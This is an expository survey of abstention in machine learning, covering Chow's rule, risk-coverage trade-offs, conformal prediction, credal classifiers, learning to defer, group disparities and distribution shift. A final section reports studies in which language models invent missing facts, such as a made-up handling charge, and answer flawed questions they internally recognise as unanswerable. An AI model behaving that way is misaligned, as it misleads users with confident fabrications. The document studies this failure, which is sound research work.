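The same reasoning applies when some errors are worse than others. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to missing a tumour, 0.1 to a false alarm and 0.05 to abstaining, and let p be the probability of a tumour. The expected loss is p for answering "healthy" and 0.1(1 − p) for answering "tumour", so abstaining has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.05 and 0.5. The classifier should therefore abstain when p is 0.1, although "healthy" would be right 90% of the time. When p is 0.6, it should answer "tumour",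 despite a 40% chance of being wrong.

The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if d is 0.2, it is enough to know that a class has a probability above 0.8. It makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors in the estimate do matter when they put it on the wrong side of the threshold. If d is 0.1 and the answers that a classifier gives with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, each answer has an average loss of 0.25, compared with 0.1 for abstaining.

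Calibration prevents this. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that the best policy for a system with no other information is to treat calibrated probabilities as the true ones. That policy may still be poor if every case gets the same confidence, as in the earlier example.

### Trading coverage for risk

Developers often can't put a number on d, the cost of abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot, where the cost of disengaging is hard to compare with the cost of a wrong decision. They instead study the trade-off between selective risk and coverage, which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) had analysed for data without noise in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

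The classifier gives each answer a confidence score and abstains if the score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

The system in the earlier example gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A perfect score would rank all 100 errors below the correct answers, so selective risk would reach zero at 90% coverage. A random score would leave selective risk at 10% at any coverage. The score in the example falls between the two, with a selective risk of 5% at 80% coverage.

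*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pick a point on the risk-coverage curve. A developer can fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise selective risk. Either choice implicitly sets how harmful abstaining is relative to an error. If the classifier would get 12% of the cases just below the threshold wrong, the developer is treating the fallback as about 12% as harmful as an error. Working out that figure is useful because it may be very different from the target.

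Geifman and El-Yaniv also showed how to use labelled examples held back from training to put an upper bound on a threshold's selective risk, with high confidence. Suppose the classifier answers 300 of these examples at some threshold and gets them all right. If its true selective risk were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is below about 1%.

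Trying several thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so the method divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong bound among them. With ten thresholds, each gets 0.5%, and the same 300 correct answers support only a weaker bound on the error rate, about 1.8%. With 5,000 examples, a binary search tries only 13 thresholds.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network got about 6.5% of the images wrong when it answered all of them. With a target risk of 1% and 99.9% confidence in the bound, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96%. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and it covers only the cases the classifier answers.

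### Choosing the confidence score

The guarantee holds for any score, but a classifier with a poor score has to abstain more often to meet the same target. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The first was the network's highest class probability, and the second was based on how much the network's output varied when they randomly switched off parts of it. At 60% coverage, the first gave an error rate of 10% and the second gave more than 20%.

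Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best possible score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests. Let p_c(x) be the density of input x among the inputs that the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. The ideal score is the likelihood ratio

p_c(x) / p_w(x).

Among all rules that refuse the same share of correct answers, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest errors.

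The result agrees with Chow's rule. If q is the true probability that the answer is right, the ratio equals q/(1 − q) multiplied by a constant, so it ranks cases in the same order as q. The network's highest class probability is therefore an ideal score if it is calibrated. Since it often isn't, Heng and Soh look for other ways to estimate the ratio. One method measures whether the network's internal representation of a new input is closer to those of training examples it got right or to those of examples it got wrong. They combine this with the gap between the network's two highest raw class scores.

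They tested the combination on ImageNet and six variants, including sketches and corrupted photographs. With CLIP, a model trained on images and text, using the highest class probability gave an average selective risk of 8.4% across all levels of coverage. Using the gap alone lowered this to 5.7%, and the combination lowered it to 5.0%, so most of the improvement came from the gap. On Amazon product reviews under distribution shift, their best combination only reduced the average risk from 13.9% to 13.6%.

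Even the ideal ratio ranks cases only by the chance of error. It doesn't measure how serious the error would be or how well the fallback would handle the case.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of choosing between one label and none, a classifier can return a set of labels that probably includes the right one. Conformal prediction does this for any classifier. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, which works as follows with a permitted error rate α of 20%:

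1. Hold back some labelled examples that the classifier has not seen. Here there are nine.
2. Score each example as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90.
3. Multiply the number of examples plus one by 1 − α, and round up. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.55.
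4. For a new input, return every label with a score of at most 0.55, which means a probability of at least 0.45.

If the classifier gives a new image probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for fox, the set contains only cat. If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05, the set contains cat and dog. If they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the set is empty.

The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the nine examples, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set includes the true label. This is true for any classifier, but a bad one will produce large or uninformative sets. With too few examples, the method can't rule out any labels. For an error rate of 5%, step 3 gives 10 × 0.95, which rounds up to 10, but the examples provide only nine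 scores. The method must therefore return every label until there are at least 19 examples.

Researchers call the probability that the set includes the true label "coverage", but "set coverage" is a clearer name because this probability is different from the share of cases that a system answers. A classifier that always returned every label would have 100% set coverage but never give a useful answer.

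Set coverage is an average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always include the true label for group A and never do for group B, set coverage is still 90%. Ideally, it would be at least 90% for each input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can guarantee exactly this without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) adds that when inputs vary continuously, any method that is valid for every distribution has to return trivial sets. A developer can calibrate separately for groups A and B, but needs enough examples from each and has to know in advance which groups matter.

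The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only nine examples and an 80% target, there is about a 7% chance that the resulting cut-off will include the true label less than 60% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples, which usually keeps that rate between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

Conformal prediction becomes a rule for abstaining if the system answers only when the set contains exactly one label. But the error rate on the answered cases is not α. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, show that with two classes it is

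(α − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets.

Suppose α is 10%, and half of the sets contain one label while the other half contain both. A set with both labels is always right, so all the errors fall on the one-label sets, and 20% of those answers are wrong. A hospital that read "90% guaranteed" as a promise about the answers it received would see twice as many errors as it expected. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that earlier papers used incorrect or only approximately correct versions of this formula. Developers can estimate the error rate on a large batch of cases by counting the empty and one-label sets, without knowing any true labels.

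### Choosing an action from a prediction set

A system that has to act can choose the action with the best worst case across the outcomes in its prediction set. This resembles Γ-maximin, which uses a credal set of probability distributions instead of a set of outcomes. The two rules choose the same action if the credal set consists of all probability distributions over the outcomes in the prediction set.

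Simeone proves that this choice limits losses. When the set includes the true outcome, the loss is no greater than the worst case the system considered. If the set does so with a probability of at least 1 − α, the loss therefore stays within that limit with a probability of at least 1 − α. Simeone also proves that if the set is chosen well, this method finds the action with the lowest limit achievable at that probability.

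Suppose a 95% prediction set for a spot on a patient's skin contains "mole" and "eczema" but not "melanoma". Reassuring the patient has a loss of 0 for a mole, 1 for eczema and 100 for melanoma, while referring the patient to a specialist always has a loss of 3. The system picks the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the set, so it reassures the patient, and the loss is at most 1 with 95% probability. But if the other 5% is all melanoma, reassurance has an average loss of at least 5, compared with 3 for referral.

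The guarantee limits how often things go wrong, but not how badly. Simeone therefore recommends also measuring the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, where reassuring the patient carries a loss of 100. A smaller α also helps, because a 99% set would have to include melanoma and the system would refer the patient.

This proof requires set coverage to hold for the particular input, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) shows that this average guarantee also applies to decisions. So the loss exceeds its limit in at most 5% of cases overall, but those cases could all involve the same group of patients.

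Simeone treats abstaining as one more action and describes two ways to value it. A developer assessing the system alone can assign abstaining a fixed penalty. To assess the system together with the human or other system that acts when it abstains, the developer should use the result of the action eventually taken. That result includes any harm the fallback causes, which a fixed penalty only estimates.

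### Credal classifiers

Chow's rule uses one probability for each class, so it treats a 60% probability based on five past cases the same as one based on thousands. A credal classifier instead uses a set of distributions. It applies maximality to the labels, discarding a class if some other class is more probable under every distribution in the set, and returns all the classes that remain.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a related strategy for problems without noise, in which one of the candidate rules is exactly right. The classifier keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only where they all agree. Suppose inputs are numbers, those above some unknown cut-off are positive, and the training data include a negative example at 3 and a positive one at 7. The classifier labels inputs below 3 negative and inputs above 7 positive, and abstains in between.

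This strategy never makes a mistake, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other error-free strategy can answer more cases. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of cases it refuses shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many rules, there may be no such guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which any error-free method that separates classes with straight boundaries has to refuse every case.

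Real data are noisy, so credal classifiers work with probabilities. In a common method from the statistician Peter Walley, if a class accounts for n of N similar past cases, its probability ranges from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s), where s is a constant, often 1 or 2. The table shows this method applied to a tumour, with s = 2. The last two columns assume that abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error.

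| Past cases | Probability of malignant | Credal classifier | Chow's rule with observed frequency | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 malignant, 2 benign | 0.43 to 0.71 | Both labels | Abstain | Abstain |
| 60 malignant, 40 benign | 0.59 to 0.61 | Malignant | Abstain | Abstain |
| 10 malignant, 0 benign | 0.83 to 1 | Malignant | Malignant | Abstain |
| 97 malignant, 3 benign | 0.95 to 0.97 | Malignant | Malignant | Malignant |

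In the second row, the credal classifier returns one label although it will be wrong about 40% of the time, because it withholds a single answer only when it can't determine which class is more probable. A credal classifier of this kind is therefore not necessarily cautious. A rule can take into account how bad errors are only if abstaining is one of the options, as it is for Γ-maximin. Γ-maximin differs from Chow's rule only in the third row, where all ten cases agree but are too few to rule out an error rate above 10%.

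Returning two labels can be more useful than returning none. A doctor, for example, then knows which diseases to test for. How much credit such an answer deserves is less clear. If it earns half a point when one of the two labels is right, it scores the same on average as a coin toss between them. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating Credal Classifiers by Utility-Discounted Predictive Accuracy*, argue that it deserves more, since anyone who dislikes risk would prefer a certain half point to an even chance of one point or nothing.

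The constant s determines how wide the range is, and the data don't determine s. Simeone describes a set with a firmer basis, which contains every distribution within a distance r of the observed frequencies. For n past cases and k possible outcomes, the set includes the true distribution with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

r = √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Consider the task that gains 10 if it is harmless and loses 100 if it is harmful, and suppose 2 of 100 similar tasks did harm. For 95% confidence, r is about 0.15, so the probability of harm could be as high as 0.17 and the expected value of acting as low as −8.5. Under Γ-maximin, the system therefore refuses. If 200 of 10,000 tasks did harm, r is about 0.015, and the developer can be 95% sure that the expected value of acting is at least 6.2. An estimate from the raw frequencies has no margin for error, and in large samples it is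 too optimistic about half the time.

This formula requires many past cases with the same observed features, so it can't be used for photographs, because no two are identical. Developers of neural networks often train several networks instead and use the range of their probabilities. This method has no comparable guarantee, and Young's construction showed that the probabilities can all agree in a region where none of the networks had training data.

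### Networks that output a distribution over probabilities

Evidential deep learning is another approach, which trains one network to express higher-order uncertainty. The network gives each class a positive number that works roughly like a count of past cases. Outputs of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give each of two classes a 50% chance, but the first represents almost no evidence and the second a great deal. The classifier can abstain when the total of these numbers is low.

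The hard part is training the network to produce the right totals. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, analysed the two usual ways of comparing such an output with a label. Squared error illustrates the problem with both. Let y be 1 or 0 depending on the label, and let the network output a distribution over p, the probability that y is 1.

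If the loss uses only the mean of p, then (1, 1) and (100, 100) have the same loss for every label, so training gives the network no reason to choose either. The alternative is to calculate the loss for each possible p and average the results, which gives

(y − mean of p)² + variance of p.

The network can always reduce this loss by reducing the variance of its distribution over p. For a fair coin, spreading weight equally over every p from 0 to 1 gives an expected loss of 0.33, while putting all the weight on 0.5 gives 0.25. Training therefore rewards the network for putting all its weight on one value, however little data it has. Developers often add a penalty for certainty, but the remaining spread then depends on the size of the penalty.

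In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same three researchers proved that changing the loss function cannot solve the problem in general. A single label gives information about the mean of p but not its spread, so no loss based on single labels can reward a network for reporting that spread accurately.

These networks can fairly be defended as detectors of unusual inputs, because abstaining only requires a ranking. If unfamiliar inputs reliably get lower totals than familiar ones, a threshold may work even though the totals have no clear meaning. This defence does not justify using the networks' outputs in a rule such as the smooth model, where the weights on different probabilities affect the decision.

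A better approach is to collect two independent answers to each question. Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict both. Two tosses of a coin known to be fair match half the time. If the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely, they match two thirds of the time. Pairs of labels can therefore distinguish noise from ignorance, which single labels cannot do. Collecting pairs is practical when several doctors can read the same scan, but not when each input produces only one outcome.

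### Learning to defer

The methods so far don't account for who will handle the case if the classifier abstains. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed learning to defer, which compares the classifier with a specific human. If all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking the human, the best rule is to defer when the human is more likely than the classifier to be right about that particular input.

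This can reverse the decision under Chow's rule. Suppose a classifier is 85% likely to be right about a scan and the radiologist is 80% likely. Under Chow's rule with d = 0.1, the classifier abstains, and the scan goes to the radiologist, who is more likely to be wrong. On another scan the figures are 92% and 98%, and the classifier answers, although the radiologist would do better. If one consultation counts as c errors, the classifier should defer only when the radiologist's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than c. If the radiologist has time for only 50 scans, the classifier should hand over the 50 where this difference is largest, which may not be the 50 where its confidence is lowest.

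Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a network to do this. They add "defer" to the list of classes. For each training example, the loss is

−log(output for the true class) − log(output for "defer"),

but the second term counts only if the human got that example right. Suppose that for some type of scan, 60% are benign and 40% are malignant, and the human is right about 80% of them. The outputs that minimise the loss are in proportion to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44 after rounding. "Defer" has the highest output, so the network defers. Training both parts together can also produce a better team than adding a deferral rule to a finished classifier, because a small network can concentrate on the cases that the human gets wrong.

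The outputs are less reliable as estimates of human accuracy. An output of 0.44 for "defer" implies that the human is right about 80% of the time (0.44/0.56). But the network can also output 0.6, which would imply an accuracy of 150%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) identified this flaw in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* and proposed a version with separate outputs that avoids it.

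Learning to defer comes closest to the test for total harm, because it estimates the error rates of both the system and the human fallback. This requires records of the human's decisions on many of the same examples. The estimate may not hold for different people or conditions, such as a radiologist who receives only the hardest scans late in a shift.

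## Do classifiers abstain on the cases they would get wrong?

Abstaining when confidence is low removes errors only if a classifier tends to give its wrong answers lower confidence than its correct ones. How consistently it does this is called ranking, and a well-calibrated classifier can still rank its answers badly.

### Calibration and ranking

For example, a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones, much like the earlier system that gave every answer 90% confidence.

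A badly calibrated classifier can also abstain on the cases it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose it gives 99% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, and 95% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time. Abstaining below 97% confidence would remove the less accurate answers.

Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, measure calibration and selective risk separately for models that interpret medical images. On 200 tasks that required estimating a heart measurement or grading an eye disease, one model had an average calibration error of 9 percentage points and another had 13. Yet both had an average selective risk of about 23% over all levels of coverage, so the better-calibrated model gained no more from abstaining than the other did.

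Tang and Chen also added "none" to the list of possible answers to see whether its probability would help identify errors. The model gave "none" an average probability of 40% when its answer was right and 17% when it was wrong. A system that abstained when this probability was high would have withheld its better answers. They could not explain the result.

Developers often recalibrate a finished classifier by adjusting its stated confidence to match its measured accuracy. In the example with two confidence levels, this would change 99% to 90% and 95% to 60%. The cases stay in the same order, so a system that refuses its least confident fifth of cases refuses the same ones as before. Recalibration still helps a system that uses a fixed threshold, such as Chow's.

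### How far real classifiers fall short

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares classifiers with an ideal one that abstains on every case it would get wrong before abstaining on any it would get right. If a classifier's accuracy without abstention is a, the ideal accuracy is 100% at any coverage up to a, and a/c at a higher coverage c. The system in the earlier example was 95% accurate at 80% coverage, where the ideal is 100%, so its gap from the ideal was five percentage points.

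Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper limit on this gap that adds up several sources of error: labels that can't be predicted from the input, models too simple to learn the right answers, confidence scores that rank cases badly, small test samples, imperfect training and distribution shift. Abstention can't do much about unpredictable labels. If experts disagree about whether a blurred image shows a cat or a dog, no score can reliably predict which answer will count as wrong. The ideal is therefore out of reach for many real tasks.

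Ranking is easier to improve. Rabanser and Papernot tested several confidence scores on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration that divides the network's raw class scores by a constant, greatly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. It can reorder cases when there are more than two classes, but such swaps are rare. In one of their examples, it changes the confidence in two answers from 58% and 51% to 41% and 43%.

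Training five networks takes a lot of computation. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) proposes a method that needs less. It compares the predictions one network makes at different stages of its training and abstains where they are unstable.

Developers can also train a second model to predict when a classifier is wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence score, the score is missing information that developers could use to improve the classifier's ranking.

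### Unequal gains between groups

Average accuracy can improve while accuracy for some people gets worse. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on five datasets where they tend to rely on a misleading clue. For example, many patients with fluid around a lung have a chest tube to drain it, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed or treated.

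Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by the correct label and the clue, such as patients with fluid and no device. They trained classifiers in the standard way, without group information, and had them abstain when the probability of their top class was low. The table shows results for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
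|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group. The worst group's error rate therefore fell by less than a third, while the next-worst group's fell by more than three quarters.

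Unequal starting accuracy between groups does not fully explain this. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose which cases to answer without regard to group, and the real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst-performing group.

The explanation is how many errors the classifier makes confidently. Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the classifier's confidence if it is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is zero when the classifier is completely unsure. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero, both right and wrong, and leaves those far from zero.

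Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier abstains when its confidence is below 1.

| Group's average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, confident errors outnumber confident correct answers, so the classifier is more likely to be wrong when it is confident. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric distributions, including bell curves, raising the confidence threshold always increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and always decreases it if accuracy starts below 50%. Accuracy on the worst group in CelebA started below 50%. In Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, accuracy on the worst group started above 50%, but there were more confident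 errors than a symmetric distribution would produce.

Refusing cases can prevent errors even when it lowers accuracy on the cases the classifier still answers. In the last row, the classifier would have been wrong on about 56% of the cases it refused, so refusing them prevents errors if the fallback is wrong on fewer of them. But 68% of the remaining answers are wrong, and a developer who raised the threshold to make those answers more accurate would make them less accurate.

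Jones and colleagues then trained classifiers to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average loss. The groups' accuracies became more similar, and abstention now improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, though that group still lagged slightly on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. This method requires developers to know which groups matter and to label them in the training data. The original experiments used datasets chosen because classifiers were known to fail on some groups, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

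### Rare conditions

Rare diseases cause a similar problem. If a condition affects 2% of patients and a model gives everyone a 2% risk, the model is calibrated, but it misses every case while being 98% confident that the patient is healthy.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that use medical records and chest X-rays to identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients. The main model's calibration error averaged only 2 percentage points overall, but it averaged 49 points among patients who had the condition being predicted and 9 among those who did not.

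The 49-point figure partly reflects the method used to calculate it. In the example of the 2% condition, the perfectly calibrated model would have a 98-point error among patients who had the condition. The figure still shows that the model often estimated a low risk for patients who were ill.

The effect of abstention is clearer from AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. The model's AUROC was 0.74 without abstention and averaged 0.71 across different levels of abstention, although abstaining on uncertain cases should have raised it. Some of the fall came at extreme thresholds, where the remaining patients were very unevenly split between ill and healthy. But for many conditions the model also failed to improve, or got worse, at moderate thresholds. Abstention did help for some conditions where calibration errors were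 low for both ill and healthy patients.

Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average AUROC with abstention to 0.76, though the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. The reweighting also more than doubled the overall calibration error, which is another sign that average calibration is a poor guide to abstention.

### Confidence in unfamiliar cases

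A classifier can be highly confident about inputs unlike its training data, even though it has particular reason to refuse them. For example, a classifier trained on spots of 1 to 10 mm may learn that larger spots are more often malignant. It may then be most confident of malignancy when it sees a 50 mm shadow that is not a tumour.

Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap between real and ideal abstention widened as they corrupted photographs more severely, and also when a cancer classifier received tissue images from a different hospital. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result for models that interpret satellite images. Refusing the least confident 10% of cases improved accuracy on ordinary data, but the benefit shrank to zero as the data shifted further from this. For the most overconfident models, refusing those cases made the remaining answers less accurate.

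Conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee applies only when new cases come from the same source as the calibration data. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained classifiers on tissue images from three hospitals. The prediction sets included the true label as often as promised for new images from those hospitals, but not for images from two other hospitals.

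The guarantee also failed when only the proportion of images that showed tumours changed. This can happen because set coverage differs between classes. In a separate test on skin lesions, it was above the target for common moles and below it for melanoma. Suppose set coverage is 95% for benign lesions and 70% for malignant ones. If 80% of lesions are benign, overall set coverage is 90%. In a specialist clinic where half are malignant, it falls to 82.5%, although the classifier treats each kind of lesion as before.

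*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (2026) found a similar pattern in eye disease. On one outside dataset, the shortfall was concentrated in severe cases, which a clinic would least want to miss.

The size of the failure is hard to predict from tests on familiar data. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined several prediction tasks affected by the COVID-19 pandemic. Set coverage was mostly close to the 90% target on validation data but ranged from 12% to 100% on later tests.

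What matters for abstention is whether the system notices the change and answers fewer cases. Four studies used prediction sets in this way, with very different results:

- Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained models to detect kidney disease at an Indian hospital and tested them on 97 patients in Boston.
- *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026) applied a classifier of pancreatic cancers to a new group of patients.
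- *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026) tested a skin-lesion system on images from different devices.
- *The dashboard says “perfect”* trained detectors of network attacks on data from 2017 and tested them on 2018, then did the reverse.

| System | Coverage on new data | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease, one of five models | 100% | 24% |
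| Pancreatic cancer, one of four methods | 100% | 85% |
| Skin lesions | 11.5% | 93% |
| Network attacks, 2017 to 2018 | 16% | 98% |
| Network attacks, 2018 to 2017 | 46% | 42% |

The kidney model never abstained. Its accuracy was 24%, the same as a model that diagnosed every patient with the disease would get, since 24% of them had it. The test was unusually harsh because seven of the 24 measurements were missing for every patient, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data, and because the disease was much rarer in Boston than in that data.

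The skin-lesion system did much better. On familiar data, it answered 32% of cases with 98% accuracy. On new devices, its accuracy fell by only five points, but it refused almost nine in ten cases, leaving them for someone else to handle.

Abstention also caught most errors in one study of cancer genetics. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (2025) tested a classifier on 789 lymphoma samples from a dataset that differed measurably from its training data. The classifier alone got 129 wrong, and conformal prediction flagged 112 of those as uncertain. The benefit also depends on how many correct answers it flagged, since flagging every sample would have caught all 129 errors.

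Developers can restore the conformal guarantee by recalibrating on labelled cases from the new setting. Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 images from the new hospitals. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* used 1,000 images from an outside dataset and reached 90.2% set coverage against a target of 90%. But someone has to label cases at every new site, and recalibration doesn't make a poor classifier better at telling diseases apart. A kidney model that does no better than chance could meet a 90% target only by returning both labels for many patients.

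A sudden rise in refusals may at least help developers detect that the data have changed, without requiring any labels. In the network-attack tests, the abstention rate rose from about 10% to between 42% and 97% in all twelve trials, even when most of the remaining answers were wrong. But refusals can also fall when the data change. The kidney model gave a single answer for 93% of patients on familiar data and for 100% on the new data, where its answers were useless.

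## Do language models hold back when they should?

A classifier abstains on the wrong cases when its confidence score isn't reliably lower when it is wrong. Language models have this problem too, and they can also identify a question as unanswerable and still answer it.

A language model can refuse in three ways. It can say that it doesn't know or that a question has no definite answer. It can decline a request because the answer could help someone do harm, even if it is certain of the answer. And it can pause a task to ask the user for a fact or decision it needs. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others, so a chatbot that never explains how to make a poison may still invent a drug dose instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

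### Questions without an answer

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. For example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. The questions fall into six groups, shown here with an example of each.

| Kind of question | Illustration |
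|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many planets have life on them? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale information | Who won last night's match? |
| Subjective | Is Bach better than Mozart? |
| Missing details in the context | A car travels at 60 km/h. How far does it go? |
| Unclear intent | How far away is Springfield? |

Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer by saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. They used a small language model to judge the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

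The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never abstained on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made hardly any difference. On average, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) abstained about as well as one with 8 billion. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either, and they tended to be worse at it on questions whose answers had changed since training.

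Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary versions they came from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It also fell in maths and science, where reasoning training helps most. When one of these models was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

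A likely reason is that this kind of training uses only questions that have a correct answer and rewards the model for reaching it. In Tülu 3, a series of models with a published version from each stage of training, abstention fell at the stage that introduced this reward. But two reasoning models are weak evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when it reasoned for longer. A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model abstain when they should, with little increase in needless abstention.

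### Seeing the flaw and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often expressed doubts while working on a question and then left them out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in five open reasoning models, using maths problems with missing or contradictory information. The models were told to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but they abstained on only 17% to 54% of the flawed problems.

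The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they made up missing information, as when one added a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. Other times they kept returning to the flaw until they hit the length limit, without reaching a conclusion.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had recognised the flaws by interrupting them at several points and asking for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it correctly abstained at one of these points. The models could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because asking why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is.

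A second test avoids this difficulty. Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the models' internal activity whether a problem was answerable. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were right more than 80% of the time. The network therefore contained the information, though a probe can't show that the model was using it.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measures how strongly a model leans towards answering before it writes anything. This lean matched what the model then did in about 98% of cases. It was usually weaker for unanswerable questions, so the models partly distinguished them from answerable ones. But on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

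Developers can use such signals to intervene. Liu and colleagues monitored a probe while the model reasoned, and encouraged the model to abstain when the probe indicated a flaw. This raised abstention to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. However, developers may need to train several probes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that the signal transfers well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason. A probe trained on maths problems with missing numbers might not work for questions that nobody can answer.

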